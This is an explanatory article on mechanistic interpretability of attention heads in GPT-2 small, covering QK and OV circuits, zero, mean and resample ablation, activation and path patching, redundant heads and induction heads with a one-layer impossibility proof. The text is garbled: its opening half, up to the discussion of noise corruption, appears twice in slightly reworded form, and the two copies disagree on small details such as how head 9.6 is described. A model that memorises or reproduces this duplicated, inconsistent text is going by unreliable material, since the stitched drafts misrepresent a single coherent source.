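# Induction heads, name-mover heads and duplicate-token heads: what they do, how they were found and how far the findings hold

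## What is an attention head, and how can an experiment show what one does?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It carries information from earlier places in a text to the place the model is processing. Even a small model has more than a hundred heads, and training, rather than a programmer, determines what each one does. Since 2021 researchers have identified a few kinds that each appear to do one recognisable job, and have named them after it. Induction heads continue a sequence that has already occurred once in the text. Duplicate-token heads detect that a word has occurred before. Name-mover heads copy a person's name into the prediction.

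This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Most of its evidence about heads comes from experiments in which researchers disable a head, or replace its output with the output it gives on another text, and measure how the model's prediction changes. How much the result can show depends heavily on the details of the replacement.

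### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that much of this research uses, each vector has 768 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, a set of attention heads reads the residual stream and adds its results to it. A small feed-forward network (an MLP) then does the same, handling each position separately. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything added so far. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits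 into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all. Researchers label each head as layer.head and count both from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

### One matrix for where, one for what

Textbook accounts give a head four parameter matrices: query, key, value and output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the same computation needs only two products of them. One is the query-key matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^T$. The other is the output-value matrix, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. Stack the residual-stream vectors of all positions as the rows of a matrix $x$, and a head does this:

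$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{x\,W_{QK}\,x^T}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right) \qquad\qquad \text{output} = A\,x\,W_{OV}$$

The product $x\,W_{QK}\,x^T$ gives a score for every pair of positions. The head divides these scores by the square root of its internal width $d_h$ (64 in GPT-2 small) and adds a mask $M$, which is zero for the current and earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones, so that no position can attend to later ones. Softmax then turns each row of scores into non-negative weights that add up to 1, which form the attention pattern $A$. In the second formula, each row of $x\,W_{OV}$ is the vector the head would write if it attended only to that position. The head's output is the average of these vectors, weighted by attention. $W_{QK}$ therefore determines which positions the head reads from, and $W_{OV}$ determines how what it reads changes the residual stream.

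A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Take three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "to", with residual vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let the head have internal width 2, and let $W_{QK}$ be zero everywhere except for one entry of 2.83, which pairs "to" as the current token with "Mary" as the earlier one. Dividing by √2 brings that score to 2. Let $W_{OV}$ triple the first two coordinates and erase the third. At the position of "to" the head then computes:

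| Position attended to | Score after scaling | Attention weight | Vector from $W_{OV}$ | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 2 | 0.787 | (3, 0, 0) | (2.36, 0, 0) |
| John | 0 | 0.107 | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0.32, 0) |
| to | 0 | 0.107 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The head adds (2.36, 0.32, 0) to the residual stream. If the final matrix takes the logit, or raw score, of "Mary" from the first coordinate and that of "John" from the second, the head has raised Mary's logit by 2.36 and John's by 0.32. It therefore contributes 2.04 to the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. A logit difference of 2.04 means odds of about 7.7 to 1 for Mary over John.

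If we reverse the sign of $W_{OV}$ and leave $W_{QK}$ unchanged, the attention pattern stays the same, with 79% of it still on "Mary", but the head now lowers Mary's score by 2.36.

### Heads that build on other heads

In the toy example, the preference for Mary is fixed in the weights. A real head must handle thousands of names in any order, so the information that makes it pick one must already be in the residual stream, put there by earlier components. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways a later head can use an earlier head's output.

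An earlier head can affect a later one through the later head's query, key or value. In query composition, the earlier head writes at the current position and so changes what the later head matches against. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task the paper calls indirect object identification (IOI). One group of heads changes the queries of the name-mover heads so that they attend less to "John". In key composition, which induction heads depend on, the earlier head writes at an earlier position and changes how well that position matches. In value composition, the earlier head changes what information the later head moves, but not where the later head attends. Two heads linked through the value behave like a single extra head,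 whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose output-value matrix is the product of their output-value matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head.

Researchers can look for composition between heads in the weights, without running the model on any text. They multiply the matrix through which the earlier head writes by the matrix through which the later head reads, then divide the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. Size here means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Finally, they subtract the value that random matrices of the same shape would give. A high result means that the later head reads from directions the earlier one writes to, but it does not show whether the link matters on real text. The measure is also easy to get wrong. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in their matrix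 library, and the corrected diagram showed more composition than the published one.

A head's attention pattern alone doesn't establish what the head does. As the sign-flipped toy head illustrates, a head can attend to a name and lower the model's score for that name as the next token. Wang and colleagues found real heads like this in GPT-2 small, with attention patterns similar to those of name-mover heads. A bright spot in a plot of the pattern can also represent almost no movement of information, because many heads put their attention on a default token with a tiny value vector when nothing in the text matches. Weighting the pattern by the size of the value vectors corrects for this. The pattern also doesn't show what made the head attend where it did. An induction head, for example, finds its target only because a head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token one position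 forward. The earlier head's own pattern shows attention to the previous token but not its role in induction.

### Taking a head away

The direct test of what a head does is to remove its contribution and see what the model then does worse. The later layers were trained with a vector from the head in their input, so in practice researchers replace that vector with another, and their choice of replacement affects the result.

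Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation substitutes its output on one other prompt. Attention knockout leaves the head running but sets one entry of the mask $M$ to minus infinity, so that one position can no longer attend to another. The remaining attention weights grow so that they still add up to 1.

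Suppose that the toy head gets its preference from an earlier head, as real ones do, and that on some prompts it favours John by the same margin. On a prompt where it favours Mary, the interventions give:

| What the head writes | Vector | Contribution to logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Its own output | (2.36, 0.32, 0) | +2.04 |
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Mean over prompts, half favouring each name | (1.34, 1.34, 0) | 0 |
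| Mean over prompts that all favour Mary | (2.36, 0.32, 0) | +2.04 |
| Its output on a prompt favouring John | (0.32, 2.36, 0) | −2.04 |
| Its own output with attention to "Mary" blocked | (0, 1.50, 0) | −1.50 |

For the same head and the same prompt, the apparent damage ranges from zero to 4.08. The fourth row is misleading because a mean keeps whatever the reference prompts have in common, including the answer if they all share one. Wang and colleagues faced a less obvious version of this problem. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a mean over IOI prompts would have kept the signal that some name occurs twice, which is part of what they wanted to remove. They instead took means over sentences with three unrelated names, averaging within each sentence template to keep the grammar the same.

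Zero ablation has a different problem, because zero is not necessarily a neutral value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, and zeroing the head removes that offset along with the information. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suspected this was the cause. In the table, the balanced mean and zero look equally good by logit difference, but the mean still raises both names' logits by 1.34 because it removes only the information about which name comes next, not the information that a name is coming.

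Ablation can show that a head is necessary in a limited sense. On the prompts tested, with everything else working normally, the behaviour suffers when a particular replacement stands in for the head's real output. The drop measures the head's total effect, whether it acts on the logits directly or through other heads. It has to be compared with a baseline, because damaging almost any part of a model hurts performance somewhat. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated suspected induction heads and, as a control, the same number of random heads from the same layers. They also used attention knockout, which blocks only the attention that follows the induction pattern. If this does about as much harm as removing the heads entirely, then the heads contribute to the task mostly through that pattern.

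### Swapping activations between prompts

Resample ablation is one direction of a more general method, activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
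3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean one.

They then score the patch by how much of the logit difference it restores:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, a patch that brings the difference to 0 gets a score of 0.5. Researchers repeat the patched run for every head, or for every layer and position, and plot the scores.

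Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this direction denoising. They call the reverse, patching a corrupted activation into a clean run, noising. A successful denoising patch shows that the component was sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a noising patch that damages the behaviour shows that the component was necessary to maintain it, but neither result implies the other.

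Their example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour. Denoising restores it only at the neuron, because the neuron needs both words and each of the other components supplies only one. Denoising the neuron also reveals less than it might seem to, because the neuron's clean activation already includes the effects of everything upstream of it.

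A head can carry the relevant information even if patching it does not change the output. The early head in the Nobel circuit carries exactly that information, yet patching it alone does not change the output. This is a counterexample to the claim in *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts. *PatchLens* describes the same three runs and concludes that if the patched output does not change, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

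The choice of prompts matters as much as the direction, because patching finds only components that treat the two prompts differently. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre reveals the components that handle the landmark, while replacing the English sentence with its Italian translation reveals those that handle the language. Zhang and Nanda tested the effect of this choice on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. When they corrupted the second occurrence of the repeated name and patched one head at a time, scoring by logit difference, they found one of the three name-mover heads that Wang and colleagues had found. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

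Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: exchanging the name for another, or adding random noise to its vector. On clean prompts, the name-mover heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Under noise, they gave it 0.26 and the other name 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name-mover heads fully recovered the normalised logit difference after a name exchange (1.04), but recovered only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise puts the model into states it never met in training, where its parts stop working normally, and they raise the same concern about ablations. They recommend exchanging tokens wherever the task allows it. I see no strong case against this in later work, though they tested models only up to 6 billion parameters.

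## What is an attention head, and how can an experiment show what one does?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It carries information from earlier positions in a text to the position the model is processing. Even a modest language model has more than a hundred heads, and each one learns what it does during training rather than being programmed. Since 2021 researchers have identified a few kinds that each appear to do one recognisable job, and have named them after it. Induction heads continue a sequence that has already occurred once in the text. Duplicate-token heads detect that a word has occurred before. Name-mover heads copy a person's name into the prediction.

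Research on these heads is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Most of its evidence about heads comes from experiments in which researchers disable a head, or swap its output for the output it gives on another text, and measure how the model's prediction changes. The details of the swap heavily affect how much the measurement can establish, so the methods need explaining before the heads do.

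### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is used in much of this research, each vector has 768 numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a set of attention heads reads the residual stream and adds its results back to it. A small feed-forward network (an MLP) then does the same, handling every position separately. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier components have added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns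 the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Researchers label them layer.head and count both from zero, so head 9.6 is head number 6 in layer 9.

### One matrix for where, one for what

Textbook accounts give a head four parameter matrices: query, key, value and output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the same computation needs only two products of them. One is the query-key matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^T$. The other is the output-value matrix, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$. Stack the residual-stream vectors of all positions as the rows of a matrix $x$, and a head does this:

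$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{x\,W_{QK}\,x^T}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right) \qquad\qquad \text{output} = A\,x\,W_{OV}$$

The product $x\,W_{QK}\,x^T$ gives a score for every pair of positions. The head divides the scores by the square root of its internal width $d_h$ (64 in GPT-2 small) and adds a mask $M$, which is zero for the current and earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones, so that no position can attend to later ones. Softmax then turns each row of scores into non-negative weights that add up to 1, and these weights, $A$, are the attention pattern. In the second formula, each row of $x\,W_{OV}$ is the vector that the head would write if it attended only to that position. The head's output is the average of these vectors, weighted by attention. $W_{QK}$ therefore determines which positions the head reads from, and $W_{OV}$ determines how the information it reads changes the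 residual stream.

A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Take three tokens, "Mary", "John" and "to", with residual vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let the head have internal width 2, and let $W_{QK}$ be zero everywhere except for one entry of 2.83, which pairs "to" as the current token with "Mary" as the earlier one. Dividing by √2 brings that score to 2. Let $W_{OV}$ triple the first two coordinates and erase the third. At the position of "to" the head then computes:

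| Position attended to | Score after scaling | Attention weight | Vector from $W_{OV}$ | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 2 | 0.787 | (3, 0, 0) | (2.36, 0, 0) |
| John | 0 | 0.107 | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0.32, 0) |
| to | 0 | 0.107 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The head adds (2.36, 0.32, 0) to the residual stream. If the final matrix takes the logit, or raw score, of "Mary" from the first coordinate and that of "John" from the second, the head raises Mary's logit by 2.36 and John's by 0.32. It therefore contributes 2.04 to the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. A logit difference of 2.04 means odds of about 7.7 to 1 for Mary over John.

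If we reverse the sign of $W_{OV}$ and leave $W_{QK}$ unchanged, the attention pattern stays the same, with 79% of it on "Mary", but the head now lowers Mary's score by 2.36.

### Heads that build on other heads

In the toy example, the preference for Mary is in the weights. A real head must handle thousands of names in any order, so the information that makes it favour one must already be in the residual stream, put there by earlier components. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways a later head can use an earlier head's output.

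An earlier head's output can affect a later head through its query, key or value. In query composition, the earlier head writes at the current position and so changes what the later head matches against. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). One group of heads steers the name-mover heads away from "John" by changing their queries. Induction heads depend on key composition, in which the earlier head writes at an earlier position and changes how well that position matches the later head's query. Value composition changes what information the later head moves, but not where it attends. Two heads linked through the value behave like a single extra head, a "virtual attention head", whose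 attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose output-value matrix is the product of their output-value matrices.

Researchers can look for composition between two heads in the model's weights, without running it on any text. They multiply the matrix through which the earlier head writes by the matrix through which the later head reads, and take the size of the product (its Frobenius norm, the root of the summed squares of its entries). They then divide by the sizes of the two matrices and subtract the value that random matrices of the same shape would give. A high result means that the later head reads from directions the earlier one writes to, but the link may not matter on real text. The calculation is also easy to get wrong. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in their matrix library, and the corrected diagram showed more composition than the published one.

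A head's attention pattern is not enough to show what the head does, so attending to names doesn't by itself make a head a "name head". As the sign-flipped toy head shows, a head can attend to a token and write against it. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that attend to names much as name-mover heads do but reduce the model's tendency to predict them. Strong attention can also move almost no information, because when nothing in the text matches, a head may attend to a default token whose value vector is tiny. Weighting the pattern by the size of the value vectors corrects for this. The pattern also doesn't show what made a head attend where it did. An induction head finds its target only because a head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token one position forward. That earlier head's pattern shows attention to the previous token, but not how the induction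 head uses the copied information.

### Taking a head away

The direct test is to remove the head's contribution and see what the model can no longer do. Later layers always receive some vector from the head, so removing its contribution means replacing that vector with another, and the choice of replacement changes the result.

Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one other prompt. Attention knockout leaves the head running but sets one entry of the mask $M$ to minus infinity, so that one position can no longer attend to another. The first position's remaining attention weights increase so that they add up to 1.

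Suppose that the toy head gets its preference from an earlier head, as real ones do, and that on some prompts it favours John by the same margin. On a prompt where it favours Mary, the interventions give:

| What the head writes | Vector | Contribution to logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Its own output | (2.36, 0.32, 0) | +2.04 |
| Zero | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Mean over prompts, half favouring each name | (1.34, 1.34, 0) | 0 |
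| Mean over prompts that all favour Mary | (2.36, 0.32, 0) | +2.04 |
| Its output on a prompt favouring John | (0.32, 2.36, 0) | −2.04 |
| Its own output with attention to "Mary" blocked | (0, 1.50, 0) | −1.50 |

For the same head and the same prompt, the apparent damage ranges from nothing to 4.08. The mean over prompts that all favour Mary is misleading because a mean keeps whatever the reference prompts have in common, including the answer if they all share it. Wang and colleagues faced a less obvious version of this problem. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a mean over IOI prompts would have kept the signal that some name occurs twice, which is part of what they wanted to remove. They instead took their means over sentences with three unrelated names, and averaged within each sentence template to keep the grammar the same.

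Zero ablation has a different problem, because zero isn't necessarily a neutral output. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, and zeroing the head removes that offset along with the information the head carries. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and suspected this was the cause. In the table, the balanced mean and zero look equally good by logit difference, but the mean still raises both names' logits by 1.34, because it removes the information about which name comes next and keeps the information that a name is coming.

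Ablation can show that a head is necessary in the limited sense that, with everything else working normally, the model does worse on these prompts when this replacement takes the place of the head's real output. The drop in performance covers the head's total effect, whether it acts on the logits directly or through other heads. The drop also has to be compared with a baseline, because damage almost anywhere in a model hurts performance. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated suspected induction heads and, as a control, the same number of random heads from the same layers. They also used attention knockout to test the role of the induction pattern itself. If blocking only the attention that follows this pattern does about as much harm as removing the heads entirely, then the heads' contribution to the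 task depends mostly on the pattern.

### Swapping activations between prompts

Resample ablation is one direction of a more general method, activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
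3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean one.

They then score the patch by how much of the logit difference it restores:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one, a patch that brings the difference to 0 gets a score of 0.5. Researchers repeat the third run for every head, or for every layer and position, and map the scores.

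In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "denoising" for patching a clean activation into a corrupted run and "noising" for the reverse. A successful denoising patch shows that the component was sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a damaging noising patch shows that it was necessary to maintain it, but neither result implies the other.

Their example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour. Of these, only denoising the neuron restores it, because the circuit needs both words. Even that result is weaker evidence about the neuron than it looks, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the computation of everything upstream.

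An unchanged output after patching does not prove that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The early head in the Nobel circuit carries exactly the relevant information, yet patching it alone does not change the output. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes the same three runs but draws the mistaken conclusion that an unchanged output places the information elsewhere.

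The choice of prompts matters as much as the direction of patching, because patching reveals only components whose output differs between the two prompts. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre reveals components that handle the landmark, while replacing the English sentence with its Italian translation reveals components that handle the language. Zhang and Nanda tested the effect of this choice on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. When they corrupted the second occurrence of the repeated name and patched one head at a time, scoring by logit difference, they detected one of the three name-mover heads already known in that model. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

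Zhang and Nanda also compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, replacing the name with another or adding random noise to its vector. On clean prompts, the name-mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that normally steer the name-mover heads fully recovered the normalised logit difference after a name replacement (1.04), but recovered only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, where its parts stop working normally, and they raise the same concern about ablations. They recommend replacing tokens wherever the task allows it. The largest models they tested had 6 billion parameters.

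### Why researchers score by logit difference

Apart from a rescaling step before the final matrix, each vector that a head adds to the residual stream changes the logit difference by a fixed amount, so researchers can measure each head's contribution separately. A head that raises the logits of all names equally does not change the logit difference, but it can change a name's probability. Heads also don't add fixed amounts to probability. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

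Measuring effects by probability can also hide heads that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompt, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for negative effects meant −0.027 or lower. Head 11.10, which lowers the score of the right name, had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it when they measured probability but detected it when they measured logit difference.

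The logit difference can also make a harmful patch look like a partial repair. On a corrupted prompt the model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that just disrupts the model and flattens its predictions will shrink that preference. Checking the two logits separately shows when this has happened.

### Direct and indirect effects

Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every component downstream. If patching head A changes the prediction, A may have written to the logits itself, or it may have altered a later head B that did. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to distinguish these cases. They stored the activations on an IOI prompt and on a counterpart with three random names. Then they ran the IOI prompt again with A's output taken from the counterpart and every other attention head's output held at its original value. The change in logit difference is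 A's direct effect, where "direct" means "not through another attention head". MLP outputs can still change. To test a link from A to B, one uses the same frozen run to compute the altered input, or only the altered query, that B would receive. One then runs the IOI prompt with that change made to B and everything after B computed normally. The result is the part of A's effect that passes through B.

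Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the idea to any set of routes. Take two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to the residual stream. The output is $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each route through the network, and nothing stops an experimenter from treating the four as separate inputs:

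$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

A hypothesis that only some routes matter predicts that feeding unrelated text into the other routes won't change the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure how well this prediction holds with a score called the proportion explained. They divide the average change when only the supposedly unimportant routes get other text by the average change when all routes do, then subtract the result from 1. A perfect hypothesis scores 100%, and a bad one can score below zero. The score applies only to the dataset used to calculate it, and they treat the choice of dataset as part of the definition of the behaviour.

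### Two heads and an OR

A test that disables heads one at a time can miss redundant heads. Suppose heads A and B each send a signal to a later component C, which can add 4 to the logit difference. C might add 4 if it receives either signal (OR), add 4 only if it receives both (AND), or add 2 for each signal it receives (a sum).

| Heads working | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
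| B only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation starts from the top row of the OR column. Disabling either A or B alone leaves the logit difference at 4, so testing one head at a time misses both, even though disabling them together removes the behaviour. Denoising starts from the bottom row. Restoring either head alone raises the logit difference from 0 to 4, which reveals that each head is sufficient and neither is necessary. In the AND column, noising one head at a time reveals both heads, while denoising one at a time reveals neither.

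Disabling heads in combination would show whether they form an AND, an OR or a sum, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose running noising and denoising over the whole model and comparing the results. Connections found only by noising belong to ANDs, those found only by denoising belong to ORs, and those found by both belong to sums. The two searches must be equally strict, or some sums will be misclassified. Chen and colleagues note that most automated searches for circuits rely on noising and so tend to miss part of every OR. In their experiments, the ORs typically linked backup routes for the same function.

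Backup in real models is seldom as complete as in the table. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as lossy, meaning that the second head makes up part of what the first one contributed, so the case falls between the OR column and the sum column. Ablating one head then still has an effect, but a smaller one than the head's normal contribution.

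## How does an induction head continue a repeated sequence?

An induction head finds its target using information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The previous-token head records, at each position, which token came just before. Elhage and colleagues discovered this arrangement in 2021 in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Larger models contain heads that behave the same way, but it is much less certain that those heads use the same mechanism.

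### Two heads and a surname

Suppose a model has read "Mrs Dursley waved at Mrs" and must predict the next token. (Real tokenisers split "Dursley" into pieces, but treat it as one token here.)

In the first layer, the previous-token head at "Dursley" attends one place back, to "Mrs", and writes a vector that amounts to "preceded by Mrs". It does the same at every position, so "waved" receives "preceded by Dursley". In the second layer, the induction head at the last "Mrs" forms its query from the current token. It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at "Dursley" and not the key at the first "Mrs". If a match adds 5 to the attention score and everything else adds 0, the head attends like this:

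| Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Score from the last "Mrs" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| Dursley | preceded by Mrs | 5 | 0.974 |
| waved | preceded by Dursley | 0 | 0.007 |
| at | preceded by waved | 0 | 0.007 |
| Mrs | preceded by at | 0 | 0.007 |

The induction head's output-value matrix then converts the token vector of "Dursley" into a higher logit for "Dursley". The mark at that position determines whether the head attends there, and the token determines what it copies. Once the model has produced "Dursley", the same procedure leads to "waved", and the head can continue a whole passage this way.

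If the current token has not occurred before, no key matches, and the head attends to a default token instead. In Elhage and colleagues' model, this was a special token at the start of the text.

The account implies that the first-layer head matters because the second layer uses its output. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this on a two-layer model that had learned a synthetic induction task to 99.99% accuracy. Removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors unchanged, lowered accuracy to 99.98%.

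### Reading the mechanism from the weights

The shift by one position shows up in the algebra of the attention scores. Let $x$ hold the token vectors before the first layer. The previous-token head adds $A_{prev}\,x\,W_{OV}^{prev}$ to the residual stream. If the induction head's keys come from this addition and its queries come from the plain token vectors, its scores before scaling are:

$$x\,W_{QK}\left(A_{prev}\,x\,W_{OV}^{prev}\right)^T = x\left[W_{QK}\,(W_{OV}^{prev})^T\right]x^T A_{prev}^T$$

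When $A_{prev}$ puts all its attention on the previous token, the entry for positions $i$ and $j$ becomes $x_i\,[\ldots]\,x_{j-1}^T$. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j therefore depends on the token at $i$ and the token before $j$. Elhage and colleagues write this term as $\mathrm{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$. $\mathrm{Id}$ means the query uses the token at its own position, $A^{h_{-1}}$ means the key uses the token one position back, and $W$ scores every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. $W$ is the bracketed matrix above with the embedding matrix applied on both sides.

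For induction to work, $W$ has to give high scores to pairs of identical tokens. The head's output-value matrix, extended in the same way from token to logits, has to make each token raise its own logit. Nobody can check either condition by eye, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 each matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues instead. An eigenvector of the output-value circuit is a combination of tokens whose effect on the logits is a rescaled copy of the same combination, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue means that the combination raises its own logits. One number summarises the whole matrix:

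$$\text{eigenvalue score} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

The score is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive, and close to 0 for a random matrix, which has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the two-layer model, every induction head scored close to 1 for both copying and matching. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for their strong key composition with an earlier head. That selection did not guarantee high scores, because strong composition can have either sign and implies nothing about the output-value matrix.

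The test can give a matrix a perfect score even if some tokens lower their own logits. For example, with a two-token vocabulary, the matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (−2, 5) gets a perfect score because its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, but its first diagonal entry is −1, so the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues accept that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. They treat the score as strong evidence because it agreed with their inspection of the matrices by hand.

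The two-head account was incomplete even in this small model. Elhage and colleagues' corrected composition diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

### Why a single layer struggles

In a one-layer model, the key for "Dursley" can depend only on the token and its position, so it can't record that "Mrs" came before it. At best, a head can use associations learned in training, such as attending from "Mrs" to any earlier surname. Elhage and colleagues call these learned patterns skip-trigrams, because they link an earlier token, the current token and the next one. They also found that skip-trigrams produce characteristic errors. A head that makes "mind" more likely in "keep … in mind" and "bay" more likely in "keep … at bay" must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because separate functions determine where the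 head attends and what it writes.

Researchers have found one-layer heads that imitate induction in a special case. A tokeniser may encode " Ralph" as one token after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. From "R", a head can attend to the earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". It needs no information from another head because the token it attends to already contains the whole name.

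A theorem by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, makes the limitation precise. The task is to output, for every token in a text of length $n$, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank if there was none. They proved that a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, vectors of width $m$ and $p$ bits per number can do this only if

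$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant width are enough, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending a message. Alice has $k$ secret bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. She doesn't know which one, and only she can send anything. In the worst case she has to send at least $k$ bits. Now interleave their information in one text: before each of Alice's bits, Bob places a 0, except before the bit he wants, where he places a question mark. A final question mark ends the text. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is:

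$$0\;\;1\;\;?\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

The correct output at the last question mark is 0, the token that followed the earlier question mark, and this is Bob's answer. A head's output is a weighted average, so Alice can summarise her tokens' contribution as one average vector and one total weight. This summary takes a number of bits proportional to $mp$ for each head, or $hmp$ for all of them. The summaries let Bob finish the calculation and read off his bit, so together they must contain at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits. The argument fails for two layers because the second layer's keys at Alice's tokens can depend on the tokens Bob placed next to them.

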